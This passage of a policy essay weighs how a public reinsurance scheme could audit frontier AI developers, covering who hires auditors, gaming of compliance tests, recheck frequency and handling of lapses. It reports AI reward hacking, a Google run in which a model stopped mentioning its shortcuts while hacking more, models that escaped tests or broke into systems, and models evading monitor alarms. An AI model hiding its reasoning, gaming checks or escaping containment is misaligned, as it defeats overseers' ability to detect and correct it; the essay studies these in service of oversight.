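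Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, with perhaps 21 to 50 of them at METR. METR's eleven-week review of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Five reviews of that size at each of 12 developers would take about 32 person-years, which a few hundred people could manage. But evaluators usually need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, and many experts own shares in the companies they might examine. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, so a former employee can't always remove the conflict by selling.

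The re-checkers in Gujarat could also take a second sample from the same pipe and compare it with the auditor's reading. In an AI audit, a second team can check whether a developer monitored a random set of test runs, so paying auditors for accuracy could work there. But the team can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. Two honest auditors may disagree about that, and a bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would reward auditors for guessing the re-checker's opinion.

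An auditor in Gujarat could learn a factory's process in a day, but a newcomer to a frontier developer might spend weeks learning where the records are. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where clients take a long time to understand, as in financial auditing.

Audits are easier to re-check when there are fewer developers. Gujarat could afford to re-check only a fifth of its readings, but a scheme with 12 developers could have a second team repeat part of every audit.

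### Five designs for a public reinsurance scheme

The $30 billion hospital and bank accident illustrates what is at stake under each design. This example assumes that an auditor passed the model by mistake. The developer pays $100 million, its insurer $400 million, the industry pool $19.5 billion and the state $10 billion. If 12 developers split the pool's bill equally, each pays about $1.6 billion.

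All five designs divide the bill in the same way. They differ in whether the party directing the auditor is one that pays.

| Who directs the audit | What that party loses if the audit is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hires the auditor | About $1.7 billion | It also earns the profits from the model that a harsh audit would delay |
| The insurer hires the auditor | At most $400 million | It loses no more if the accident is far worse |
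| The scheme assigns an auditor from a panel, and a levy pays | $10 billion of public money | Officials don't lose their own money |
| A government body does the audit | $10 billion of public money | The same, and it may struggle to hire experts |
| An industry mutual inspects its members | $19.5 billion, shared among them | Members judge their rivals and expect to be judged in turn |

The auditor would lose little under any of them, because a firm that earned $1 million from the audit is judgment-proof too. Its reasons to be careful must therefore come mostly from fees, licences and future assignments.

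If the developer hires the auditor, the scheme gets speed and cooperation at little expense. The developer has more at stake than the insurer, but the audit is meant to catch cases where that existing stake isn't enough to make the developer careful, such as a judgment-proof start-up that couldn't pay the damages it owed.

If the insurer hires the auditor, as Weil recommends, the audit report goes to a company that pays for some of the report's errors. The developer still chooses its insurer, but an insurer that wins business by asking few questions will eventually pay more claims. This is a clear improvement for losses below $500 million.

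Having the insurer choose the auditor helps less with larger losses, because the insurer's loss stops where the next layer begins. An auditor might have time to examine only one of two safeguards. One halves the number of $500 million accidents, and the other stops a $500 million accident from growing into a $100 billion one. The insurer would send the auditor to the first, because only that one saves it money. The taxpayer would choose the second, because taxpayers would pay $80 billion of the larger loss.

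Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. A scheme could narrow the gap further by making the insurer keep a share of the public layer, as the terrorism programme does with its co-payment. A 5% share of the state's $10 billion would add $500 million to the insurer's loss and more than double its stake, but few insurers could bear 5% of $80 billion, which is $4 billion.

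Under **a panel and a levy**, the scheme would approve a group of auditors, assign them and pay them from a charge on all developers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports having a regulator choose auditors or a central fund pay them, with an oversight board that can discipline auditors, make them rotate and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns of delays and of auditors having less access to evidence than a public authority would. Private auditors may also need security clearances.

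A scheme could avoid some of the delay by assigning auditors for two or three years at a time, before anyone knows which models will need examining. It could base the levy on revenue, so that the price of an audit would no longer deter start-ups. The largest developers would then pay most of it, so the scheme would need to keep them out of decisions about fees and assignments.

**A government body** would make more sense in AI than in most industries. Governments usually use private assessors when there are too many companies for officials to handle, and Khan points out that five labs are hardly too many. Government assessors might start sooner, avoid the conflict of interest in being paid by the company they assess, and have closer access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million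 a year.

A public evaluator is hard to staff because it has to recruit from the frontier labs, which can pay more. Some recruits will want to go back, so Khan wants rules on recusal and a waiting period between jobs. She also criticises OpenAI's proposal that a developer could release its model if the government evaluator missed a deadline, because the check would then be weakest when the evaluator was busiest. If the evaluator missed a deadline, a backstop could instead briefly extend existing cover without covering the new model.

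Governments may also have other reasons to be strict or lenient. They want their own AI companies to succeed, and they make security decisions that companies find arbitrary. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily in June 2026, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI called the government's recent interventions excessive.

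**An industry mutual** has the most private money at risk, as long as its members also fund the pool. They would pay only $19.5 billion of a $100 billion accident, but that is nearly 50 times what the insurer would pay. Members also understand the technology, and nuclear plant owners have long accepted inspections through their own industry bodies. A mutual of a dozen AI companies would be more awkward because each would inspect direct competitors, and might overlook a competitor's fault in the hope of the same treatment. The largest members could also fail a small rival for reasons unrelated to safety.

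The AI watchdog that the Trump administration was considering in July 2026 would somewhat resemble a mutual. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which US brokerage firms fund and the SEC oversees. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, funded by the industry and with a board of independent technical experts. Such a body wouldn't depend on any one developer for its fees. But the industry would still have influence over it, and it wouldn't cover losses as a mutual does. Finra doesn't pay for brokers' failures, and nothing in the reported plans would make the AI version pay for a developer's accident.

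The panel suits the public layer best, because the party choosing the auditor would act for the taxpayers who pay above $20 billion, and the panel can use the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. It also needs the fewest new experts on the public payroll. Officials would still be spending other people's money, so they need checking too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could have another team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of auditors whose work doesn't hold up. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by letting the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, though the July text doesn't require a different verifier to do it.

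Insurers could keep hiring their own auditors for the bottom layer, and the government could run the classified tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single payment model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they wanted progress on alternatives to developer-paid auditing by the end of 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Developers may therefore pay the auditors under many of the first contracts. A backstop that began soon would probably have to accept those auditors at first, but it could send a second team to repeat part of their work.

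## Box-ticking and the gaming of compliance tests

Assigning auditors at random and re-checking their work makes their reports more honest, but a developer can pass an honest audit without becoming safer. A scheme that requires developers to monitor every run in which a model uses software tools is again an example.

A company could write a monitoring policy but leave the monitors off for half its runs. An auditor who samples the runs would probably catch this.

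The company could instead monitor every run, but do so by reassigning engineers who were sealing the test environment. The auditor would correctly confirm that the monitors work, and would have no reason to ask what those engineers used to do.

Officials might instead count the monitors' alarms and refuse cover to developers with too many. Engineers would then adjust the model until alarms became rare, and the model might learn to avoid whatever sets them off while misbehaving as often as before. This is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure loses its value as a signal once people gain by scoring well on it, even if nobody lies.

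### How a test can pull effort away from better work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding measurable work can backfire. If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws time away from the others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers have less reason to spend time teaching creative thinking. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

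A frontier developer is in a similar position. An auditor can check that it ran the required tests, kept its access logs and recorded who approved a release. It is much harder to check whether a researcher followed up an odd result in training, or whether an engineer rebuilt a test environment because something about it seemed wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has 10 units of safety effort. Each unit of audited work cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 1 point, and each unit of unaudited work cuts it by 3.

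| | Audited units | Unaudited units | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 4 | 6 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Test requires 8 audited units, total effort stays at 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Test requires 8 audited units, total effort rises to 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 + 18 = 26 |

Suppose the earlier 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion accident is the risk with no safety work, and each point removes 1% of that risk. The state would then expect to pay $80 million a year if the developer did no safety work. It expects to pay about $62 million without the test and about $69 million with the test and no extra effort, so the test leaves taxpayers worse off. If total effort rises to 14 units, the expected payment falls to about $59 million.

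The test adds four audited units, worth 4 points in total. Each unaudited unit the developer gives up to make room for them subtracts 3 points. The test therefore helps only if the developer gives up fewer than one and a third unaudited units, so more than two and two-thirds of the four audited units must come from added staff or hours.

The same test can only improve a developer that did two units of audited work and nothing else, because it would raise that developer's cut in risk from 2 points to 8. An eligibility test is most useful with the worst developers and most likely to do harm at the best ones, which have valuable unaudited work that the test could displace.

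Whether total effort rises may depend more on staff than on money. A $300 billion company could afford to hire more engineers to keep cover worth $80 million a year, but if it has to comply within a month, it will reassign the engineers it has. A year's notice would give it time to hire. Officials could also require only a few controls, each of which blocks a known route to disaster. An hour spent on monitoring or on protecting a model's weights may do as much good as any other use of the developer's time.

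Tying cover to a company's published goals could draw effort away from other work in the same way. In November, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety priorities had no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The omission is weak evidence of how much alignment research Anthropic does, and the company publishes a lot of it. But if cover depended on meeting the roadmap's goals, managers would have a reason to move researchers from alignment to the listed goals.

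### What happened in cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to enlarge the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would work out which security measures stopped attacks and offer discounts to customers who used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this largely did not happen.

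Most cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data, even if it did so badly. It could also say that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and forget that some old accounts didn't have it. Insurers couldn't tell good security from bad using these answers, so most set prices by revenue and industry and did little to reward customers for improving their security.

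Competition helped keep the questionnaires in use. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that brokers and clients pressed for light assessments, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose customers to rivals. Insurers also had poor evidence about which controls worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise demand "symbolic safeguards" that reduce lawsuits without making systems safer.

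The best evidence on the other side comes from a broker. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims between November 2020 and November 2021. For each question, its analysts calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = chance of a claim after answering no ÷ chance of a claim after answering yes

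A figure above 1 means that companies with the control had fewer claims. Tools that automatically enforce secure settings scored 5.58, far more than any other control. Controlling who has administrator rights on desktop computers scored 2.92, and aiming to fix serious flaws within a week scored 2.19. The three questions about multifactor authentication scored 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84 separately, but answering yes to all three scored 1.44.

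Some questionnaire answers therefore predict claims, which is a reason not to dismiss the forms altogether. The figures for multifactor authentication fit Schwarcz and Wolff's account, because a company that used it only in some places could tick the box and be no safer. Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance advice, and its figures are correlations, so companies that enforce secure settings may have fewer claims simply because they are better run.

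The highest score also shows how a good predictor can be a poor eligibility test. About 96% of companies answered yes to the question about secure settings. If the 4% that answered no were 5.58 times as likely to have a claim, they would account for only about 19% of claims. An insurer that turned them all away would still face the other 81%.

How thoroughly a company applies a control seems to matter as much as whether it has the control at all. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of a company's computers covered by intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. A yes-or-no question would miss that difference, so an AI scheme could ask what share of test runs a developer monitored instead of whether it monitors them.

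Trout and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in US regulators' data, they compared the five with the lowest loss ratios to the five with the highest. The five lowest averaged 29%. The gap between the two sets was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They infer that insurers who choose and supervise their customers carefully have fewer and smaller claims.

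The numbers are weak evidence for that inference. Each quartile contains only five insurers, and sorting insurers by loss ratio produces a gap even if they differ only in luck. A few huge claims in a bad year would widen that gap. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more or by choosing customers who were already careful, neither of which makes anyone safer.

Trout and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence, a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the whole economy grew by 250%. Insured companies may differ from the rest in ways besides having insurance, but the gap is large.

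Cyber insurers have since improved their checks. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and broadly agree on requiring certain controls, including multifactor authentication. He and his colleagues think that if reinsurers had pressed for such minimums earlier, the controls might have spread in time to limit the ransomware surge. A public reinsurer could insist on minimum controls more easily than any cyber insurer could, because a developer couldn't switch to a less demanding rival, although it could still lobby for weaker requirements.

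### How Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts

The Goodhart effect is usually hard to see because the measure that should reveal a problem has stopped working. Google recorded figures for one case.

AI models learn partly by trial and error. A program scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Some models find ways to score well without doing the task, such as editing the tests that check their code. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model often mentions such a shortcut in the reasoning it writes before answering, so developers read that reasoning for warning signs.

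*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's safety work on its new model, including a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes.

| | Change during the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
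| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An official who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking in its solutions, the number it carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the penalty. The model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Google measured this in one small run that wasn't part of any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The company cites the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

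An eligibility test could create the same pressure deliberately. If the state refused cover to developers whose models often wrote about cheating in their reasoning, a developer could qualify by training its models not to mention it. Officials could avoid this by using the reasoning to decide what to investigate, but not who passes. They could also require each developer to declare whether it had rewarded or penalised written reasoning in any training run. An auditor can check that declaration against the training records, and should do so even if the company means to comply, since Google applied its penalty by accident.

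### Remedies

Four remedies could make an eligibility test harder to game, but none of them deals with every problem.

| Remedy | Paperwork without practice | Effort moved to audited work | A measure that stops tracking risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced and changing tests | Strong | Partial | Strong while the tests stay secret |
| Outcome and incident data | Strong, but only after something goes wrong | Strong where losses are common | Weak if officials reward low counts |
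| Penalties for misstatement | Strong if the statement is specific | None | None |
| Developer keeps part of the loss | Partial | Strong if the share is large | Strong if the share is large |

**Unannounced and changing tests.** A developer that knows which eight units an auditor will check will work on only those eight. If the scheme publishes the list of dangers but auditors choose what to examine on the day of the audit, the developer has to spread its effort over everything they might pick.

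Surprise drills are especially good at exposing safety procedures that exist only on paper. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing for AI agents, which means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. For example, testers might corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others spread the error. An auditor could test the company itself similarly, by faking a model's escape from a test environment at three in the morning and timing how long it takes someone to stop the run.

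New tests can also reveal what old ones missed. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet. Testing each model only once, at release, would not have detected this.

A developer that loses cover because of a test it has never seen will complain, with some justification, that it couldn't prepare. The scheme could publish the standard and keep only the questions secret. Secret questions would also help officials measure gaming. If a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in a public set and 91% in a secret set of equal difficulty, the developer has probably prepared for the public one. Officials would have to replace the secret questions regularly, since each use gives the developer a chance to learn them.

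Compliance tests work well when past losses show what to test. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began collecting confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong. They turned the findings into recommended practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts regard the claims project as a major reason.

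Frontier AI has no catastrophes to study, so a public reinsurer would have to learn from near misses, which are easy to hide. If officials held each near miss against the developer, Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, would look worse than a company that never searched.

Trout reports that cyber insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI scheme should therefore punish a developer for concealing an incident but not for having one. It could also refuse to renew cover until the developer hands over a full technical account of any serious incident.

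Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should require incident reports early instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California's first data breach law.

**Penalties for misstatement.** *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models when an insurer should check up on customers who may exaggerate their security to get a discount. For information companies, it uses a yearly breach rate of about 1.5% and a typical loss of $170,000. Suppose the insurer investigates after every breach and refuses to pay anyone who lied. Lying then costs a customer

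0.015 × $170,000 = $2,550

a year on average, so any larger discount makes it worthwhile. The insurer would need a further penalty, such as a fine, to make lying unprofitable. The attraction of this approach is that it is cheap, because the insurer investigates only about 15 of every 1,000 customers a year.

A public backstop can't refuse to pay, because that would hurt the victims. But officials could investigate after each near miss, and fine the company or prosecute the executive who signed a false declaration.

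Officials can punish a false statement only if it is specific enough to be proven false. "We monitored all 4,200 tool-using runs in March" is specific enough, but "we maintain robust monitoring" isn't. Developers will prefer vague statements for the same reason that they would promise little in a published framework, so the application form should require numbers. Even then, a developer can report truthfully while moving its engineers from unaudited to audited work, or while using a measure that training has made unreliable.

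A developer that must pay part of the loss from an accident has a reason to do any work that prevents one, whether or not an auditor can see it. Trout lists deductibles and co-payments first among insurers' tools against moral hazard. The developer's share may have to be very large to encourage work that nobody can check.

In the worked example, one unit of unaudited work lowers the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident by 3 in 100,000, which saves $3 million a year in expected losses. Under the earlier split, the developer pays about $1.7 billion of the loss through its deductible and its share of the industry pool, so the unit saves the developer only about $51,000 a year. If the unit costs $1 million, it would pay for itself only if the developer bore a third of the loss, or about $33 billion.

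A share that large would take nearly $32 billion off the state's bill and cut the $300 billion company's gain from public cover from $80 million to about $48 million a year. If passing the eligibility test costs $50 million a year, the company would no longer apply unless the law made cover compulsory. A developer therefore has less reason to submit to the test as the share it keeps grows.

The calculation leaves out the customers, staff and political goodwill that a company would lose after a catastrophe. Those losses may be the main reason careful developers do unaudited safety work today, and a backstop that pays only for liability wouldn't cover them. But a start-up worth $5 billion can't bear a third of a $100 billion loss, whatever its contract says. For such a company, officials would have to rely mainly on work that auditors can check, and some of its most useful safety work might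 go undone.

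## How often eligibility must be rechecked

Even an eligibility test that nobody has gamed describes a developer only on the date of the test. A warehouse that passes a fire inspection in January will probably be much the same the next January, because walls and sprinklers change slowly. In the same year, a frontier developer may train several models, give them new tools and rewrite its safety rules.

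If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly audits. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, and at that rate task length would grow about tenfold in a year. It also reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

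### What tenfold growth implies about risk

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model may finish a week-long task much faster than a person would. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

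Tenfold growth in the horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. Let *h* be the model's horizon and *t* the time a person needs for a task. A simple curve of the kind METR fits is

chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

Suppose the horizon grows from 4 hours to 40 hours between two audits. On a cyberattack that would take an expert 40 hours, the model's chance of success rises from about 9% to 50%. On a one-hour office task, its chance of failure falls from 20% to about 2%. The same progress could therefore reduce the small, frequent claims that private insurers pay while making a disaster more feasible. The risk of a disaster also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

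The trend also provides little evidence about work that a computer can't score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. A reported horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anything from 17 to 92 hours. For the version of the test introduced in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

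Officials can therefore use the trend to decide how often to test, but shouldn't refuse cover because a model's horizon has passed some number of hours. They also need the power to shorten the interval without new legislation. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

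### Three, six or twelve months

The longest recheck interval available is four times the shortest. The slower growth rate below is the trend METR measured from 2019 to 2025, when AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months.

| Check | Interval | Growth in task length between checks, at a 3.6-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 tests of an AI agent | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
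| Licensed verifier's report under the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Illinois compliance audit | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

AIUC-1 has the shortest interval but is the narrowest check, because it covers a product and not the whole company. Deeper checks every quarter would strain the few people qualified to do them. Five reviews as long as METR's November one, at each of 12 developers every quarter, would take about 130 person-years of work annually.

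A scheme can find a reasonable interval by weighing the cost of checking against the cost of a lapse that nobody notices. Let *C* be the cost of one check, *λ* the average number of serious lapses a year, *D* the extra expected cost to the state for each year that a lapse continues, and *T* the years between checks. If lapses begin at random and every check catches them, each lasts *T*/2 on average. The yearly cost is

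C ÷ T + λ × D × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C ÷ (λ × D))

The $300 billion company's accidents cost the state $80 million in an average year. Suppose a serious lapse doubles that risk, so *D* is $80 million, and the company has one lapse every five years. If each check costs $1 million, the best interval between checks is about four months. If lapses are four times rarer, or each check costs four times as much once the developer's own staff time is included, the best interval is about eight and a half months. These inputs are invented, but because of the square root, a fairly large error in any of them changes the interval only modestly. A yearly check would be too infrequent across most of that range.

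A quarterly check would probably have found the gap in Anthropic's request classifier within three months instead of eleven.

### How quickly bank examinations go stale

Bank supervisors have faced this problem for decades and have seen enough bank failures to measure it. US examiners visit banks and give each a CAMEL rating, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), for its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. In the late 1980s many banks went years between visits, and hundreds failed.

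Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how well the ratings on file for 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 predicted which 244 of them would fail between April 1988 and March 1990. For comparison, they built a statistical model from seven ratios in banks' quarterly accounts, such as equity and overdue loans as shares of assets. They then counted how many of the failures were among the 10% of banks that each method ranked worst. A random 10% of banks would include about 10% of the failures.

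| Ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by examiners' ratings | Failures caught by the accounts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| From the last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| From the last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| From all of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings on file | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

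Fresh ratings performed about as well as the model. Once the sample included ratings three quarters old, the model did better, and on the oldest ratings it did better by a very wide margin. Cole and Gunther conclude that after about two quarters a rating is no longer better than the public accounts.

The study covers one banking crisis, though failures in other two-year periods from 1988 to 1992 gave similar results. Examiners never meant the rating to forecast failure, partly because a low grade is supposed to prompt a rescue. But the finding still weakens the case for a yearly AI audit, because banks in the 1980s were changing much more slowly than frontier developers are now, and the results of a yearly examination were already too old to rely on alone.

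In 1991 Congress made yearly bank examinations the general rule, but small, strong banks could wait eighteen months. Banks rated 4 or 5 were generally examined twice a year. Between visits, supervisors used quarterly accounts to decide which banks to examine early and where to send their most experienced staff.

A public reinsurer could copy this arrangement. Developers would file signed figures every month, including the computing power they used, the share of tool-using runs they monitored, how many people could copy a model's weights, and any near misses. Officials would send auditors early if the figures changed sharply.

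The accounts model worked partly because examiners had visited the banks and made them admit bad loans, which corrected the accounts that the model used. Monthly figures from AI developers would likewise become less reliable if nobody audited them. More importantly, such a model needs about 50 to 100 failures to learn from, according to Cole and Gunther, and frontier AI has had no catastrophe. Officials could use the monthly figures to see that a developer had changed, but not to estimate how much more likely an accident had become.

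### Events that should prompt a recheck

In response to the objection that nobody can insure a technology that changes fundamentally within months, Weil points out that business liability insurers already write policies one year at a time. Those policies cover a company's operations as a whole, and insurers adjust the premium as the operations change. For example, workers' compensation insurers set a price from the employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year.

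He would insure the developer instead of each model. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates within the range the insurer had already evaluated. A new frontier training run, a release of a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those evaluated would trigger re-underwriting, in which the insurer assesses the customer again and may change the terms. A public reinsurer should also recheck eligibility after serious incidents and changes to the safety framework.

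| Event | Who would know first | When the recheck should happen | How the trigger could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier training run | The developer and its computing supplier | Before training starts, then before anyone uses the model | The developer adds abilities through further training of an old model |
| Release of weights | The developer | Before release | A check afterwards comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies |
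| Serious incident or near miss | Often only the developer | Within days | The developer doesn't notice, or keeps quiet |
| Changed framework | The developer, then the public | Before the change takes effect | Many small edits add up to a weaker framework |
| Capabilities beyond those evaluated | Whoever runs the right test | As soon as a test shows them | Nobody runs the test |

The failures in the last column are why eligibility should be rechecked on a schedule as well as after triggers. Anthropic didn't notice Claude's January intrusion until August, so a recheck triggered by the incident would have come seven months late. A scheduled audit doesn't depend on the developer noticing an incident. Triggers are still useful because a new model might arrive a week after an audit.

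If a developer releases a model's weights in 2027 and loses its cover in 2028, copies of the model may still cause harm in 2029. A scheme that pays only for accidents during the policy year would not compensate those victims. A scheme that also pays for every later accident takes on a liability that rechecks cannot reduce, so it should charge for that liability, or refuse it, before the release.

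### Models that stay inside the company

A scheme that rechecked developers only when they released a model would have missed some of the most capable systems of late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

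The sources are anonymous, and what counts as "far more powerful" is unclear. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

Keeping a model private removes some risks, since criminals can't buy access to it. But the company's staff may still connect it to code, computers and research tools, sometimes with the public product's filters switched off. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of one recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Stricter release rules protect customers, but if they don't cover internal use, a developer can avoid them by using its strongest model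 only in-house.

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, so officials would have a precedent for covering it in the recheck. The recheck could start with an inspection of weight security and containment when a developer plans a training run. The developer would then need a second approval before letting the model use software tools outside a sealed test, even if it didn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, so containment has to be ready before testing starts.

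Auditors would also need access to the newest model. Lorica points out that METR had internal data when it assessed research speed at Anthropic, but not unrestricted access to unreleased models. METR's review of catastrophic risk, published on November 5, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. At the latest rate, the horizon would have doubled about once in the nearly four months between those dates. Even if the review was correct for July, an insurer may have learned little from it about the models Anthropic had in November.

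### When a developer fails in mid-term

Suppose an auditor finds in March that the $300 billion company has stopped monitoring a fifth of its tool-using runs. Its cover runs until December, but the scheme could cancel it immediately. If insurance is optional, the company could keep serving its thousands of customers, so the chance of an accident would stay the same and victims would lose a source of payment. If insurance is compulsory, the company would have to stop operating. Because so few companies are behind most deployments, that could interrupt hospitals and banks all over the country.

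A staged response would do less damage. These terms are only an illustration.

1. On the first day, the scheme tells the developer and its insurer what is wrong. Cover continues for models already in use, but new training runs and new models get none.
2. The developer has 30 days to restore the monitoring, and auditors sample its latest runs to check.
3. If the fault remains, the scheme adds a surcharge each month.
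4. After 90 days, officials can end the cover, with enough warning for customers to switch to another supplier.

The surcharge can be based on the earlier figures. The state's normal expected cost for this company is $80 million a year, or about $6.7 million a month. If the lapse doubles the risk, each month of continued cover costs taxpayers another $6.7 million on average. Charging the developer that amount pays for the added risk and gives it a reason to fix the lapse quickly. If the scheme waits until day 30 to charge, taxpayers bear the first month's $6.7 million, which is worth paying to avoid stranding the customers. A developer short of money might be unable to pay the surcharge, so the freeze on new models would put more pressure on it.

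A developer that knows it has a 30-day grace period can break a rule for that long without paying a surcharge. To prevent this, officials could backdate the surcharge to the start of the lapse and give no grace period for a second offence. A developer that conceals a lapse deserves harsher treatment. The state could still pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, as far as the developer's assets allow. In the federal flood insurance programme, by contrast, residents cannot buy cover if their community is suspended for failing to enforce the building rules.

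Rules for a crisis need to be even more lenient, because a serious accident would prompt a recheck, and several developers could fail it at once if they shared the same weakness. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. They add that this would be worse if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as happened after September 11.

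An accident should therefore trigger an investigation but not automatically end anyone's cover. The scheme could extend existing policies for a fixed period, at a higher price, while auditors checked each developer for the same fault. If a model were an immediate danger, officials would need the legal power to order it switched off, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. Cancelling the developer's insurance would be slower, and if the model then caused an accident, the policy would no longer compensate the victims.

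## Flood and crop insurance as tested examples of conditional public cover

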